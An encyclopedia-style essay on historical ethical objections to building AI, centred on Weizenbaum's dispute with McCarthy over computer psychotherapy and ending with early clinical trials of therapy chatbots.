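# Ethical objections to building artificial intelligence, and the argument that advanced AI could not be understood or controlled

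## What kind of objection this is, and who first raised it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do things that people do by thinking, such as playing chess, translating a letter or holding a conversation. Critics have opposed it for as long as the field has existed, and one wrote almost a century before it began. Some doubt that it will work. Others object on ethical grounds that certain machines should not exist, or that certain jobs should stay with people even if a machine could do them well. A related argument is that the makers of sufficiently complex machines would no longer understand them, and so could not control them.

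An objection in principle is a claim that AI research, or some use of AI, is wrong even if the system works as intended. Writers often confuse such objections with complaints about performance. Telling the two apart requires some understanding of what the machines do.

### Programs, trained networks and ELIZA

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out in order. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) compared the computer to a clerk who does sums on paper, following a book of fixed rules that he has no authority to depart from. The computer holds its rules in part of its memory. One instruction might be to add the number in one memory slot to the number in another. Another might be to jump to a different place in the list if a certain slot contains zero, which lets the machine repeat steps until some condition holds. Turing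 explained that one writes a program for a complex task by asking a person how he does it and translating the answer into instructions.

A trained network comes about differently, because nobody writes down the rules for the task. Engineers set up a large number of simple arithmetical units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple fixed function f:

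output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. Suppose a network is meant to read handwritten digits. Its weights start out random, so its output is useless. The engineers feed in the brightness of each dot in a picture of a 7. A training program compares the output with the right answer, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many thousands of pictures, the network can usually classify digits in new pictures.

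People write the program that trains a neural network and can explain each line of it, but they do not choose the network's weights, of which a large modern network has billions. Turing wanted to allow for a machine that works even though its builders, having used a largely experimental method, cannot satisfactorily describe how. He then decided not to admit every kind of machine and considered only digital computers. A trained network can run on a digital computer and still be a machine whose builders cannot satisfactorily describe how it works.

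Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who became one of the field's best-known ethical critics, developed the program ELIZA between 1964 and 1966, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. ELIZA used hand-written rules. As Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA*, key words in the user's sentence trigger rules that take the sentence apart, and other rules build a reply from the pieces. If someone types "You are very helpful", the program replaces "you" with "I", cuts the sentence into parts, puts the last part into a ready-made frame and prints "What makes you think I am very helpful?" When it finds no key word, it prints something like "Please go on" or returns to an earlier remark.

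The most famous set of rules, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who turns a patient's statements into questions. Weizenbaum chose that setting so that he would not have to give the program any knowledge of the world. Users confided in it anyway. His secretary, who knew it was a program, reportedly asked him to leave the room while she used it.

### Impossible, disappointing or wrong

The claims that AI is impossible, that it has disappointed, and that nobody should build or use it are separate and need different evidence.

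The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a limited version of the impossibility claim. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, recruited him to evaluate its AI work under Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. According to Brey (2001), the invitation came through Dreyfus's brother Stuart, a computer specialist there. In 1957 Simon had predicted, among other things, that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared the forecast with actual results. He reported that the chess program by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had lost its last official game, in 1960, to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

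Dreyfus wanted to explain why progress had slowed, since a lost chess game shows only that it was slow. He argued that people rely on a vague awareness of many cues at the edge of attention. They can also pick out what is essential in a situation and tolerate ambiguity without first listing every possible meaning. He held that describing intelligent behaviour in the language of a digital computer always leaves these abilities out. He sorted intelligent activity into four types and concluded that programmers could capture two of them. Significant progress on the other two would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only existing prototype.

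None of this bears on whether such a computer would be a good thing. Dreyfus distanced himself from the moralists and theologians who said no machine could love or make moral choices, and complained that they never defined what kind of machine they had in mind. His claim even weakens the case for a ban, since there is no need to ban something impossible. At most, it gives an ethical critic a reason to object to giving machines tasks they will do badly, and that objection no longer applies once a machine does the task well. His opponents also argued about what computers could do. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked his later suggestion that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong.

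The most consequential statement of the charge that AI had disappointed came from Britain. The Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's academic research, asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. His survey opens the *Lighthill Report* of Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973). After two months of reading and correspondence, he found that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised". Machine translation had received enormous sums and produced very little. The best chess programs played like experienced amateurs at a county club, and handwriting recognition looked completely out of reach.

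He singled out one general cause, the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities open to a general-purpose program grows far faster than the body of knowledge it works on. In chess, for example, 30 legal moves at each turn give 900 ways to play the next two turns and 729 million ways to play the next six. The survey caused British academics and funders to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade.

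Lighthill did not object to the purpose of the work. He thought one branch, which he called advanced automation, was respectable, and described it as an effort to replace human beings with machines for industrial, military or scientific purposes. He counted guided missiles among automation's "remarkable achievements". Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, attributes the criticism to a principle Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. Agar also shows that the council gave early direction to the supposedly independent survey.

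John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, replied that Lighthill's classification left out the field's main scientific activity, the study of problem solving in its own right. He granted in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the research had been "only moderately successful". The two men disagreed over results and how to count them. Poor results are a reason to cut a budget or change a method, but this kind of objection no longer applies if the results improve.

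One passage in Lighthill's survey comes closer to ethics. He wrote that problem solving is no good without the capacity to feel and to relate to other people, because without that capacity there is no way of seeing which problems are the right ones. A moral critic could build on this point, but Lighthill used it to show how much further the programs still had to go.

Later progress has weakened both assessments. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, and software now routinely reads handwriting. Such progress does not weaken an objection in principle, and if anything makes it more urgent. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, a moral critic who warned repeatedly about the dangers of automation, overrated the chess programs of his day. He told a philosophers' meeting in 1959 that they could already answer a master's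 moves with textbook replies into the middle game, a remark Dreyfus quoted as an example of credulity. Dreyfus himself thought the programs were a dead end, but neither he nor Lighthill supplied the moral premise needed to reach a conclusion about what people ought to do.

### The research, its uses and its consequences

Ethical objections to artificial intelligence may target the research itself, a particular use, or the foreseeable consequences. Someone who believes that only God may create a thinking being objects to the research, and no rule about how companies use the results will satisfy him. Weizenbaum objected to using computers as psychotherapists, and a person can share that objection while accepting the same programming techniques in a chess program. An early objection to foreseeable consequences is Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to *The Press* predicting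 that machines would come to rule over people. A prediction can turn out false, and people might also find a way to prevent the outcome while keeping the machines.

In practice these kinds of objection overlap. A critic of computer psychotherapy may mean that patients will get worse, which a clinical trial could disprove. He may also mean that it is wrong to offer a suffering person an imitation of sympathy, even if every patient recovers. An objection in principle can also rest on consequences if the harm comes from machines that work as intended, as with Butler's machines, which cause trouble because they work so well.

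### The early critics

Butler, an Englishman who later became known as a novelist, was living in New Zealand when he sent his letter to a Christchurch newspaper under the name "Cellarius". The letter applied Darwin's theory, published four years earlier, to machinery. Butler observed that machines develop much faster than animals or plants, and that their usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection. People keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and he expected this power to become for machines what intellect has been for humans. In the end, he wrote, "we shall find ourselves the inferior race". Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly, much as people treat horses and dogs, because they would need humans to repair them and build their successors. He thought people would probably be better off, but he objected to the machines' supremacy however well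 they treated people.

He concluded that people should destroy every machine at once, and added that if this was impossible, their servitude had already begun. It is unclear how far he meant this, since the same letter imagines a fertile union between two steam engines. But his last point is a serious one, because people can come to depend on machines so much that they can no longer give them up, before anyone has decided to keep them.

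Turing's part in this history was to collect objections. In his 1950 paper, he asked whether machines can think, and proposed to settle the matter by testing whether a machine could pass for a human being in a typed conversation. Two of the objections he listed have a moral side. The theological objection holds that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to every man and woman but to no animal or machine. Turing answered that this limits God's omnipotence, since God could give a soul to an elephant if He saw fit, presumably along with a better brain, and could do the same for a machine. He argued that building such a machine would no more usurp God's power to create souls than having children does. He added that theological arguments had a poor record, and recalled biblical verses once quoted against Copernicus.

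Turing stated the theological objection as a claim about what machines cannot do. His remark about usurping God's power answers a different objection, that people should not try to build such machines. That answer works only for a believer who accepts his comparison between building them and having children.

Turing gave less time to what he called the "heads in the sand" objection, that "the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful", so we should hope and believe that they cannot think. He traced it to the wish to see mankind as superior to the rest of creation, which he thought was especially strong in intellectuals because they prize the power of thinking. He judged the argument too insubstantial to refute and suggested consolation instead, perhaps in the transmigration of souls. His dismissal of the inference is fair, because the fact that an outcome would be dreadful is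 no evidence that it is impossible. But if thinking machines would have dreadful consequences, that is a reason not to build them, and Turing's joke does not answer it. He seems to have partly recognized this, since he remarked that people who hold this objection or the previous one would probably not be interested in any criterion for machine thought.

Wiener, who taught at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In a 1960 paper, he warned that a machine may act too fast for people to step in before the damage is done.

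Jacques Ellul and Lewis Mumford objected to computers as part of a much broader criticism of technology, which better programs would not have answered. Ellul, a French sociologist, argued in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, that the search for the most efficient method in every activity had become a force in its own right, and that people now fit their aims to it. Mumford, an American historian of cities and technology, described modern states as "megamachines" with human beings for parts. The blog essay *darwin among the machines* notes that his book *The Pentagon of Power* (1970) discusses Butler's letter.

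Weizenbaum worked in the field himself. He was disturbed by how readily ordinary people confided in ELIZA, and by the enthusiasm of those who saw it as the beginning of automatic psychotherapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people ought not to hand certain tasks to computers, even if computers can perform them.

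## Weizenbaum's case that some tasks should never be given to computers

The subtitle of Weizenbaum's book, *From Judgment to Calculation*, contrasts choosing in the light of human experience and values with deciding by explicit rules. Weizenbaum thought that people in technological societies had come to accept only calculation as reasoning, and that the computer had strengthened this habit but not started it. He called the habit instrumental reason, meaning reasoning only about the means to a given end. Someone who reasons only this way can compare methods of fighting a war but cannot ask whether the war is right.

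One of Weizenbaum's examples was a group of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing in Vietnam. They did not think moral opposition was enough, so they suggested the widespread use of landmines instead. A lecturer at the University of St Andrews retells the story in slides that share the title of Weizenbaum's book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*.

John McCarthy, who had defended AI against Lighthill three years earlier, wrote in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976) that when the Defense Department puts wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, he wants to criticise the assumptions, not rationality or logic. That reply fits a bad forecast better than it fits the landmines, because the scientists' calculations about the landmines may have been sound. It also depends on McCarthy's use of "rationality" to mean correct reasoning of any kind,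 whereas Weizenbaum was attacking people who recognise no other kind of thought.

### The argument from a machine's experience

Weizenbaum's argument about tasks runs as follows:

1. Nobody can set a limit in advance on how intelligent a computer might become.
2. A computer would learn about the world through experience that necessarily differs from a human being's.
3. Its intelligence would therefore always be alien to human intelligence over a certain range of human affairs.
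4. Some tasks within that range require human understanding.
5. People should therefore not give those tasks to computers.

Unlike Dreyfus, Weizenbaum began by granting that computers might become very intelligent. He wrote in the book that he saw "no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" a computer could in principle attain. He also thought it wrong to argue that computers cannot do something merely because nobody yet knows how to make them do it. He meant his conclusion to hold for very capable machines as well as feeble ones.

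In the second step, Weizenbaum used "socialization" to mean how a person or machine acquires knowledge from its dealings with the world. He thought the difference between the two cases was so obvious that it was ludicrous even to ask about it, and according to the preface of *Human-like Computers*, he did not bother to answer. Elsewhere in the book he gave a reason, in a passage that the physicist Greenberger (1977) quoted with approval in *Book-review complaint*. He wrote that an organism is defined largely by the problems it faces, and that human beings face problems "no machine could possibly be made to face".

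The first three steps describe machines, and the last says what people ought to do. A moral premise has to connect them, because a reader could agree that a computer's intelligence is alien and still want it to decide court cases if its verdicts were fair. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, the Stanford computer scientist Buchanan (1976) drew this premise from the last chapter of Weizenbaum's book. He read Weizenbaum as holding that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than "whole persons". In this view, computers can never fully understand human problems because they must ignore the parts of human experience that no language can describe, so it is wrong to put them in charge of tasks that require understanding of those problems and empathy with the people who have them.

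Weizenbaum also stated a weaker rule. Since nobody has any way of making computers wise, he wrote, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". Because of the word "now", a sceptic about current technology could accept this rule and drop it after a breakthrough. The argument from experience would still apply after a breakthrough, so it needs closer examination.

### A draft review and its corrections

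McCarthy circulated a draft review in the spring of 1976, and the two men argued about it over the computer network that then linked American research laboratories. Weizenbaum responded to the draft on 16 April, and McCarthy replied two days later. McCarthy said he would revise the draft further and promised to drop or reword a sentence linking the book to the politics of the New Left, the radical student movement of the 1960s. He thought he should also reword a remark about academic politics at MIT. In September, Weizenbaum (1976) told Buchanan by e-mail that McCarthy seemed disinclined to change the review, so Weizenbaum let his reply stand as printed in issue 58 of the SIGART bulletin, a periodical for AI researchers. The April messages are good evidence of what the two men thought, but McCarthy's wording in them differs from that of his published review.

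In Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, the reply goes through five "main points" that McCarthy had found in the book.

| Main point in McCarthy's draft | Weizenbaum's correction |
|---|---|
| Computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as humans. | He had set no limit on their reasoning power. He had called their intelligence alien to some human affairs. |
| There are tasks that computers should not be programmed to do. | This was "genuinely a main point". |
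| Science has led people to a wrong view of the world and life. | Any system of thought impoverishes people's view when they accept no other. |
| Science is not the sole or even the main source of knowledge. | He defended the claim, and asked whether McCarthy knew by science who his own father was. |
| Certain people and institutions are bad. | He would call very few people bad, though he thought the Department of Defense was "on the whole bad". |

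Weizenbaum added that the book's main point, if it had just one, was that no single way of seeing the world is enough to understand it, whether science, religion, a political dogma or the metaphor of the computer.

On the fourth point, McCarthy admitted that Weizenbaum had caught him in a misstatement. He revised his claim to say that science is the main reliable source of general knowledge, including knowledge about human behaviour, but said he was not satisfied with this version either. Much of the disagreement on this point had been about the word "knowledge", which McCarthy had first used without saying that he meant general laws and not everyday facts.

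The first point was a misreading, and McCarthy did not repeat it. By January 1977 he was reporting that Weizenbaum set no limit on the problems computers could solve, except those that required understanding humans. By then McCarthy had also reviewed the book for *Physics Today*. Greenberger complained in the magazine that McCarthy was the wrong reviewer because Weizenbaum had severely criticised his work, and compared the choice to letting the wolf tend the sheep.

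In their 1976 dispute, McCarthy observed that if a task should not be done at all, computers should not do it either, and Weizenbaum said he was right. Weizenbaum later turned this idea into a minimal rule for computer scientists, which Fuchs-Kittowski (2023) quotes from a conference working group on computers and ethics: "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do". The two men disagreed about tasks that people ought to do but that, according to Weizenbaum, computers ought not to do, mainly psychotherapy.

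### Whether a computer could understand people

McCarthy disputed the inference that a computer's intelligence would be alien because its experience differs from a human's. He pointed out that people who are deaf and blind still come to see the world in a way surprisingly similar to everyone else's, which shows that a mind can reach a shared understanding through very different senses. This counterexample refutes Weizenbaum if a computer's experience is alien because it lacks eyes and ears, but not if it is alien because a computer doesn't live as humans do. Deaf and blind people still live a human life, in which they get hungry, grow up in the care of other people and expect to die.

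The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate at Stanford who had worked with Buchanan on a program for identifying molecules, stated the stronger version better than Weizenbaum had. He reviewed the book for the *New York Times* and sent McCarthy the text in March. Lederberg (1976) thought most of the argument against machine intelligence consisted of repeated assertions of personal faith, but he found one "persuasive kernel" in the idea that the compassion and judgment in human understanding draw on a lifetime of having been human, which he summed up as "having shared love". He thought it both unlikely and undesirable that anyone would offer machines that privilege.

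In Lederberg's version, machines lack the experience partly because people decline to give it to them. If so, the gap is partly a matter of choice, and the original's "necessarily" is too strong. He also extended the test to human beings, saying that the people we trust for ethical leadership must justify that trust on the same grounds. By this standard, a cold and isolated judge might be no better qualified than a computer.

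Ten years later, in a second exchange with Weizenbaum, McCarthy went further than his counterexample. In *Reply to Weizenbaum* (1986), he set no limit on people's eventual ability to understand humans well enough to put that understanding into a program. He added that a program might even learn by experiment how humans work and come to know more about them than they know about themselves, as humans do with viruses, dogs and apes. He called this "just an opinion", did not think the problem was ready to be worked on, and compared the dispute to one about whether humanity will ever travel to other galaxies.

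The comparison with dogs depends on what "understand" means. A vet knows far more about a dog's liver than the dog does, and can often predict the dog's behavior. Weizenbaum could have granted that a computer might have that kind of knowledge about people. He was asking whether it could know what a divorce or a prison sentence is to the person who goes through it, and a vet has no comparable knowledge of being a dog. The analogy could also have alarmed him, because a scientist who experiments on viruses is studying objects.

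Benjamin Kuipers, then at MIT's AI laboratory, agreed with Weizenbaum that an enormous cultural gulf would inevitably separate an intelligent computer from human beings. *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book, "Computer Power and Human Reason"* (Kuipers, 1976), written after he attended a short seminar with Weizenbaum, sets out seven points that he thought the book's harsh accusations had obscured. Kuipers argued that social scientists can say a good deal about how much culture a psychiatrist must share with a patient, or a judge with the people in court. A computer would share too little, so using one in these roles would be inappropriate "as a technical judgment, rather than as a moral judgment".

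This is a serious problem for the argument from experience. The fear that a computer judge will misunderstand the defendant is an objection to poor performance, and it would not apply to a machine that understood defendants well. Weizenbaum believed that no such machine could exist, so the point would have made little difference to his advice. But his argument supports an objection in principle only if we add the premise that people are entitled to have someone who has lived a human life decide certain things about them, however accurate the alternative may be.

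Buchanan doubted whether the moral premise he had found in the book could support Weizenbaum's case. The idea of a whole person is hard to apply, he wrote, and people sometimes want others to treat them as less than one. Voters, for example, want the officials who count ballots to treat them as anonymous. Showing that computers lack some human capacity does not settle whether people may use them in place of humans, since that still depends on what counts as dehumanising. Buchanan also warned that, taken to extremes, the argument implies that the worst human decision makers are better qualified than the best program could ever be.

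Weizenbaum's reply to McCarthy contains an answer to the voting example, though he wrote it before Buchanan's review appeared. He accepted that a surgeon needs some psychological distance from the patient to cut into living flesh, and that everyone has to take a clinical attitude towards other people in many situations. But he asked that the surgeon keep, "somewhere in his inner being", a perception of the patient as a whole person. On this reading, an election official does nothing wrong by counting anonymous ballots, provided he does not come to see voters as nothing more than ballots. This modified rule is easier to defend, but it concerns the attitude of the person doing the work. A computer has no attitude, so the rule alone does not determine whether using one is like having a callous surgeon or like using a scalpel.

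### What machine therapy would do to people

Weizenbaum also argued that machine psychotherapy, however well the computer understood its patients, would change how people picture a human being, and that the change would be "prohibitively costly to human culture". In the book he asked how a psychiatrist who saw himself as an information processor following rules could regard a patient. In his reply he was more concerned with the patient, who he said must never be led to regard himself as a mere object. He feared that treatment by computer "necessarily induces" this self-image, and he called that basically his whole objection to it.

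McCarthy had asked what could be wrong with such treatment if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain, also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what harm it did to the patient and the surgeon. McCarthy agreed with him about lobotomy but preferred to say that it does not cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities.

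Weizenbaum later adopted a usage very like McCarthy's, saying that he could not see how a computer could "cure" people in a sufficiently broad sense of the word. If a real cure leaves a patient's sense of himself intact, and machine therapy damages it, then machine therapy fails to cure. This is awkward for Weizenbaum because it turns his objection into a prediction that the treatment will have a harmful side effect, which researchers could look for in patients.

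Lederberg came close to proposing this. He revised his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* after exchanging comments with Weizenbaum, who at one stage wrote that he was "stunned" by Lederberg's response. In a paragraph on therapy in the new version, Lederberg asked whether ELIZA's users were really confused, or whether many of them found the dialogue useful while knowing that they were at best talking to themselves. He also asked whether researchers could show by experiment that such a program helps patients, at a cost that justifies it. He was sceptical, but did not treat his scepticism as conclusive. He argued that patients do most of the work of gaining insight themselves, and that a machine might help them in the same way a book does.

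For someone who knowingly uses a therapy program, a self-help book is a better comparison than lobotomy, since nobody thinks such a book teaches its readers that they are objects. A defender of Weizenbaum could reply that a book doesn't answer back or replace a human listener, and that Weizenbaum's secretary confided in ELIZA even though she knew it was a program. In 1976 nobody had the evidence to decide between these views. Researchers have since run clinical trials of machine therapy, but trials that measure only symptoms don't show whether the therapy changes how patients see themselves, which was Weizenbaum's worry.

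McCarthy did not want anyone to deploy a computer psychotherapist either. He knew of no program he would support, and thought it was too early to work on one until people understood mental processes better. His practical advice for 1976 was therefore close to Weizenbaum's, but unlike Weizenbaum, he expected the reason for caution to disappear one day.

Kuipers shared the concern about how people see themselves. He reasoned that people have fewer ethical responsibilities to a machine than to a human being, so it would be bad to encourage the belief that man is "only a machine". But he thought that AI research had the opposite effect on researchers, because the difficulty of imitating human abilities increased their respect for human beings. Weizenbaum, however, was worried about patients and the general public, who do not experience firsthand how hard it is to program common sense.

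Lederberg answered the larger historical fear that a successful imitation of the mind would excuse people for treating one another as mere machines. He argued that the people behind the most savage tyrannies he could find in history, including Nazism, were certain that a special vital force sets living beings apart, and believed that one people or creed had more than an equal share of it. He thought people who study the mechanisms of life are too absorbed in its complexity for holy wars. The Nazi example shows that people can commit atrocities without a mechanical view of man, but not that such a view is harmless. The argument made by Weizenbaum, who had fled Germany as a boy, required only that the mechanical view makes cruelty easier.

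Lederberg did agree with Weizenbaum that people should not delegate moral decisions to machines. In his first version, he ended the passage on "shared love" by saying that those who deify machines deserve the human sacrifices that may follow. In the revised version, he wrote instead that giving up human responsibility for moral decisions, through lazy delegation to machines or superstitious deference to abstractions, could "once again ignite the holocaust". This may be the change Lederberg (1976) meant when he told Buchanan that he had altered one sentence after Weizenbaum pointed out an unintended interpretation.

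### "Obscene" research and the case of speech recognition

In his last chapter, Weizenbaum described two kinds of project that computer scientists should refuse. He called the first kind obscene and wrote that merely thinking about such a project ought to cause "feelings of disgust in every civilized person". His example was a proposal to couple an animal's visual system and brain to a computer, which he considered an attack on life itself. He also included any plan to substitute a computer for a human function that involves "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love", such as psychotherapy. The second kind has irreversible side effects that nobody can entirely foresee.

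The appeal to disgust drew the most criticism. The education writer Stephen Downes admires Weizenbaum's case that science needs moral constraints but finds his argument for their basis weaker. Disgust has been an unreliable guide in the past. Many people were once disgusted by the dissection of corpses, which medical training came to depend on. Disgust also varies between people, and Weizenbaum's formula deals with this only by implying that anyone who doesn't feel it is uncivilised.

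McCarthy asked for a definition of obscenity, and asked how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of not being guilty of it. He suggested that Weizenbaum illustrate the difference by comparing two researchers on language, the linguist Noam Chomsky and Roger Schank, who wrote programs meant to understand English. McCarthy had a political reason for asking. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby was working on computer therapy, and McCarthy wrote that once people regard such work as based on an obscenity, many will ask how to prevent it. Supporters of technology assessment wanted society to examine new technologies before adopting them. McCarthy believed that their movement was trying to gain the power to approve research, and that Weizenbaum was helping it.

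McCarthy was suspicious of a sentence in Weizenbaum's book saying that people with a clear sense of their own identity have no need to ask how to act. In his experience, vague standards like this appealed to would-be priests. He had seen this in encounter groups, a form of group therapy popular at the time, whose leaders asked people who they were and rejected every answer as trivial or wrong. Weizenbaum was baffled, because he had meant that people don't need experts to tell them right from wrong. After rereading the passage, McCarthy accepted that Weizenbaum was not setting himself up as a judge, but maintained that others would use such a sentence to do so.

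Weizenbaum said he was not asking anyone to adopt his criteria. He wanted each scientist to find the courage to say no when an "inner voice" called an act wrong. Buchanan objected that nobody knows what another person's conscience tells him, so we do not necessarily feel safer knowing that he has consulted it. Weizenbaum's reliance on an inner voice also conflicts with his appeal to a reaction that "every civilized person" ought to have, because an inner voice has authority only for the person who hears it. If obscenity is a private standard, it gives Weizenbaum a reason to refuse the work himself but no ground for telling Colby to stop.

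The dispute over the word reflected a difference in values about whether a refusal needs reasons. Molecular biologists had proposed a moratorium on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Weizenbaum asked in the book why they felt they had to give a reason, when the duty to exempt life from "the madness of treating everything as an object" should be enough. McCarthy observed that the biologists were apparently worried only about something infectious escaping from the laboratory. Buchanan objected more strongly, arguing that the research promised great health benefits as well as dangers, and that the public and its representatives could not make informed decisions if scientists gave no reasons for halting or continuing it. He saw "just as much madness" in assuming that one's own research decisions need no justification.

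Weizenbaum could have answered that a demand for reasons is rarely neutral. In the Vietnam story, the scientists assumed that only a certain kind of reason would count, and their search for one led them to landmines. But this supports giving moral reasons openly rather than giving none.

Buchanan also thought the rule about irreversible side effects was far too broad, because it would rule out research on energy, communication, transportation and almost anything else interesting enough for people to apply in the next century. He preferred Wiener's view that people and computers should each be given what is properly theirs. In practice, this meant that a competent manager understands the basis for a program's decisions and is willing to override them, and that a program should be able to show its line of reasoning when asked. Buchanan granted that programs are often hard to understand, a problem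 to which Weizenbaum had devoted a chapter, but he saw this as a shortcoming for researchers to work on. Kuipers added that until somebody knows what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility, a human being must be responsible for anything it does.

Speech recognition was Weizenbaum's main example of the side-effect rule. He questioned what the technology was for, whereas he found the idea of computer therapy disgusting in itself. According to *And finally …*, another set of St Andrews slides, he doubted that speech recognition would serve ordinary users, since it might cost too much even for a large hospital. He thought the navy might use it to control ships by voice, and governments might use it to listen in on telephone calls.

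McCarthy's draft accused Weizenbaum of saying that the Defense Department funded the research in order to snoop on conversations. Weizenbaum denied having said or implied this. He had written that the chief sponsor saw the project as a long step towards a fully automated battlefield, and had added his own opinion that large organisations would use the results for snooping. In support, he cited a *New York Times* report of August 1975 that the National Security Agency eavesdropped on virtually all cable and telex traffic leaving the United States and sorted it by computer. The report mentioned only non-telephone communications, and Weizenbaum concluded that the agency left out calls because machines could not yet recognise speech.

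Lederberg wrote that machines that interpret speech might make large-scale wiretapping irresistible and destroy the telephone as a private medium, but might also free millions of office workers from the mindless task of typing out other people's words. He was less confident than Weizenbaum about deciding which innovations are dangerous. Speech recognition has since become a routine feature of telephones, so the argument from cost has failed, but the argument about surveillance has not, since cheap transcription makes it easier to monitor calls on a large scale. This part of Weizenbaum's case concerns consequences, so one can accept it without believing that any research is obscene.

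### The challenge to a debate

McCarthy ended his April message by challenging Weizenbaum to an oral debate at MIT. He complained that exchanging polemics drew attention to verbal slips and away from their considered positions. He wanted to leave out academic politics, the sources of their views and whether the Defense Department was good or bad. He proposed debating questions such as whether science had become a "slow-acting poison", as the book claimed, whether a computer could ever understand humans, and whether a concept of obscenity can apply to research. He also asked whether it is immoral to connect an animal's brain to a computer, or to try to write a program for psychiatric treatment if it is tested for benefits and side effects with the usual medical precautions.

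Evidence could in principle settle parts of this dispute, such as whether patients come to see themselves as objects and whether governments monitor calls by machine. It could also settle whether a computer can understand humans, but only after the two sides agreed on what understanding consists of, which they had not done in 1976. No experiment could settle whether it is wrong to wire an animal's brain to a computer.

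By assuming that testing machine psychiatry for benefits and side effects is the right precaution, McCarthy takes for granted the main point in dispute, that the morality of the program depends on its results. He thought that once such programs existed, people should discuss them in terms of costs and benefits. Weizenbaum asked what people would become if they accepted that as the only way to discuss them. Lederberg found it difficult to engage Weizenbaum on particular policies because anyone who compares a policy's costs and benefits is already using instrumental reason. Weizenbaum wrote that it was "no wonder we talk past one another," since McCarthy had defied him to show a way to knowledge besides science, and he had asked in return whether there could be an authentic model of man that did not rest on moral and philosophical thinking.

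## Psychotherapy by computer, from ELIZA to clinical trials

Psychotherapy was Weizenbaum's main example of a task that people should not give to computers. Researchers have since given computers that task and measured patients' outcomes, so parts of his objection can now be compared with evidence.

### Several hundred patients an hour

*A computer method of psychotherapy* (Colby, Watt and Gilbert, 1966) seriously proposed the kind of computer therapy that ELIZA parodied. Kenneth Colby and his colleagues wanted to help mental hospitals that were short of therapists. They wrote that one time-sharing computer, which serves many people at separate terminals by switching rapidly between them, could handle "several hundred patients an hour". The human therapist would help to design and run the system, and would no longer be limited to one patient at a time. They said the program was not yet ready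 for clinical use, and that its value depended on the method proving beneficial.

Weizenbaum quoted these passages in the introduction to his book, which the magazine Computers and People (1976) reprinted. He had assumed that one person can help another with emotional problems only by sharing in the experience of them, largely through empathy. He was astonished that a practising psychiatrist would replace this with "pure technique". Colby's group did not think they were leaving out anything essential. They described a human therapist as an information processor whose decision rules determine what he says and when, and they admitted that programming those rules to a human standard would take considerable work.

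Colby also argued that herding thousands of patients into hospitals was itself dehumanising, and he hoped computers might help to undo the damage. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined rows of terminals, like telephone booths, where people could talk for a few dollars to an "attentive, tested, and largely nondirective psychotherapist". He granted that no program was good enough yet, but said that some human therapists weren't either.

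The shortage that worried Colby persists. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) report in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* that only 48% of people in the United States who need mental health care receive it. For many of the rest, the alternative to a chatbot is no treatment. Weizenbaum usually compared the machine with a good therapist, which makes it look worse than a comparison with no treatment would.

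### Two standards for judging a treatment

McCarthy would have judged computer therapy by its tested benefits and side effects, and Weizenbaum by whether it led patients to see themselves as mere objects, even if their symptoms improved. Weizenbaum also had an objection that no measurement could settle. *The Limits of Computation*, an essay on ELIZA, quotes a passage from his book in which he conceded that computers can make psychiatric judgments and may sometimes reach "correct" ones. But he wrote that they would always do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

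### What the trials found

The first randomised trial of a mental health chatbot tested Woebot, an app that teaches techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. In this therapy, patients learn to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. College students used Woebot for two weeks while a comparison group received only written information. The 2025 review *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports that depression fell more in the Woebot group, with an effect size of about 0.44, and that anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups.

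An effect size of this kind, written d, expresses the difference between two groups in units of the ordinary spread of scores:

d = (average in one group − average in the other) / standard deviation

If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.44 means about two thirds of the treated group do better than the average person in the comparison group. That is a moderate benefit, and many of the students would have noticed no difference.

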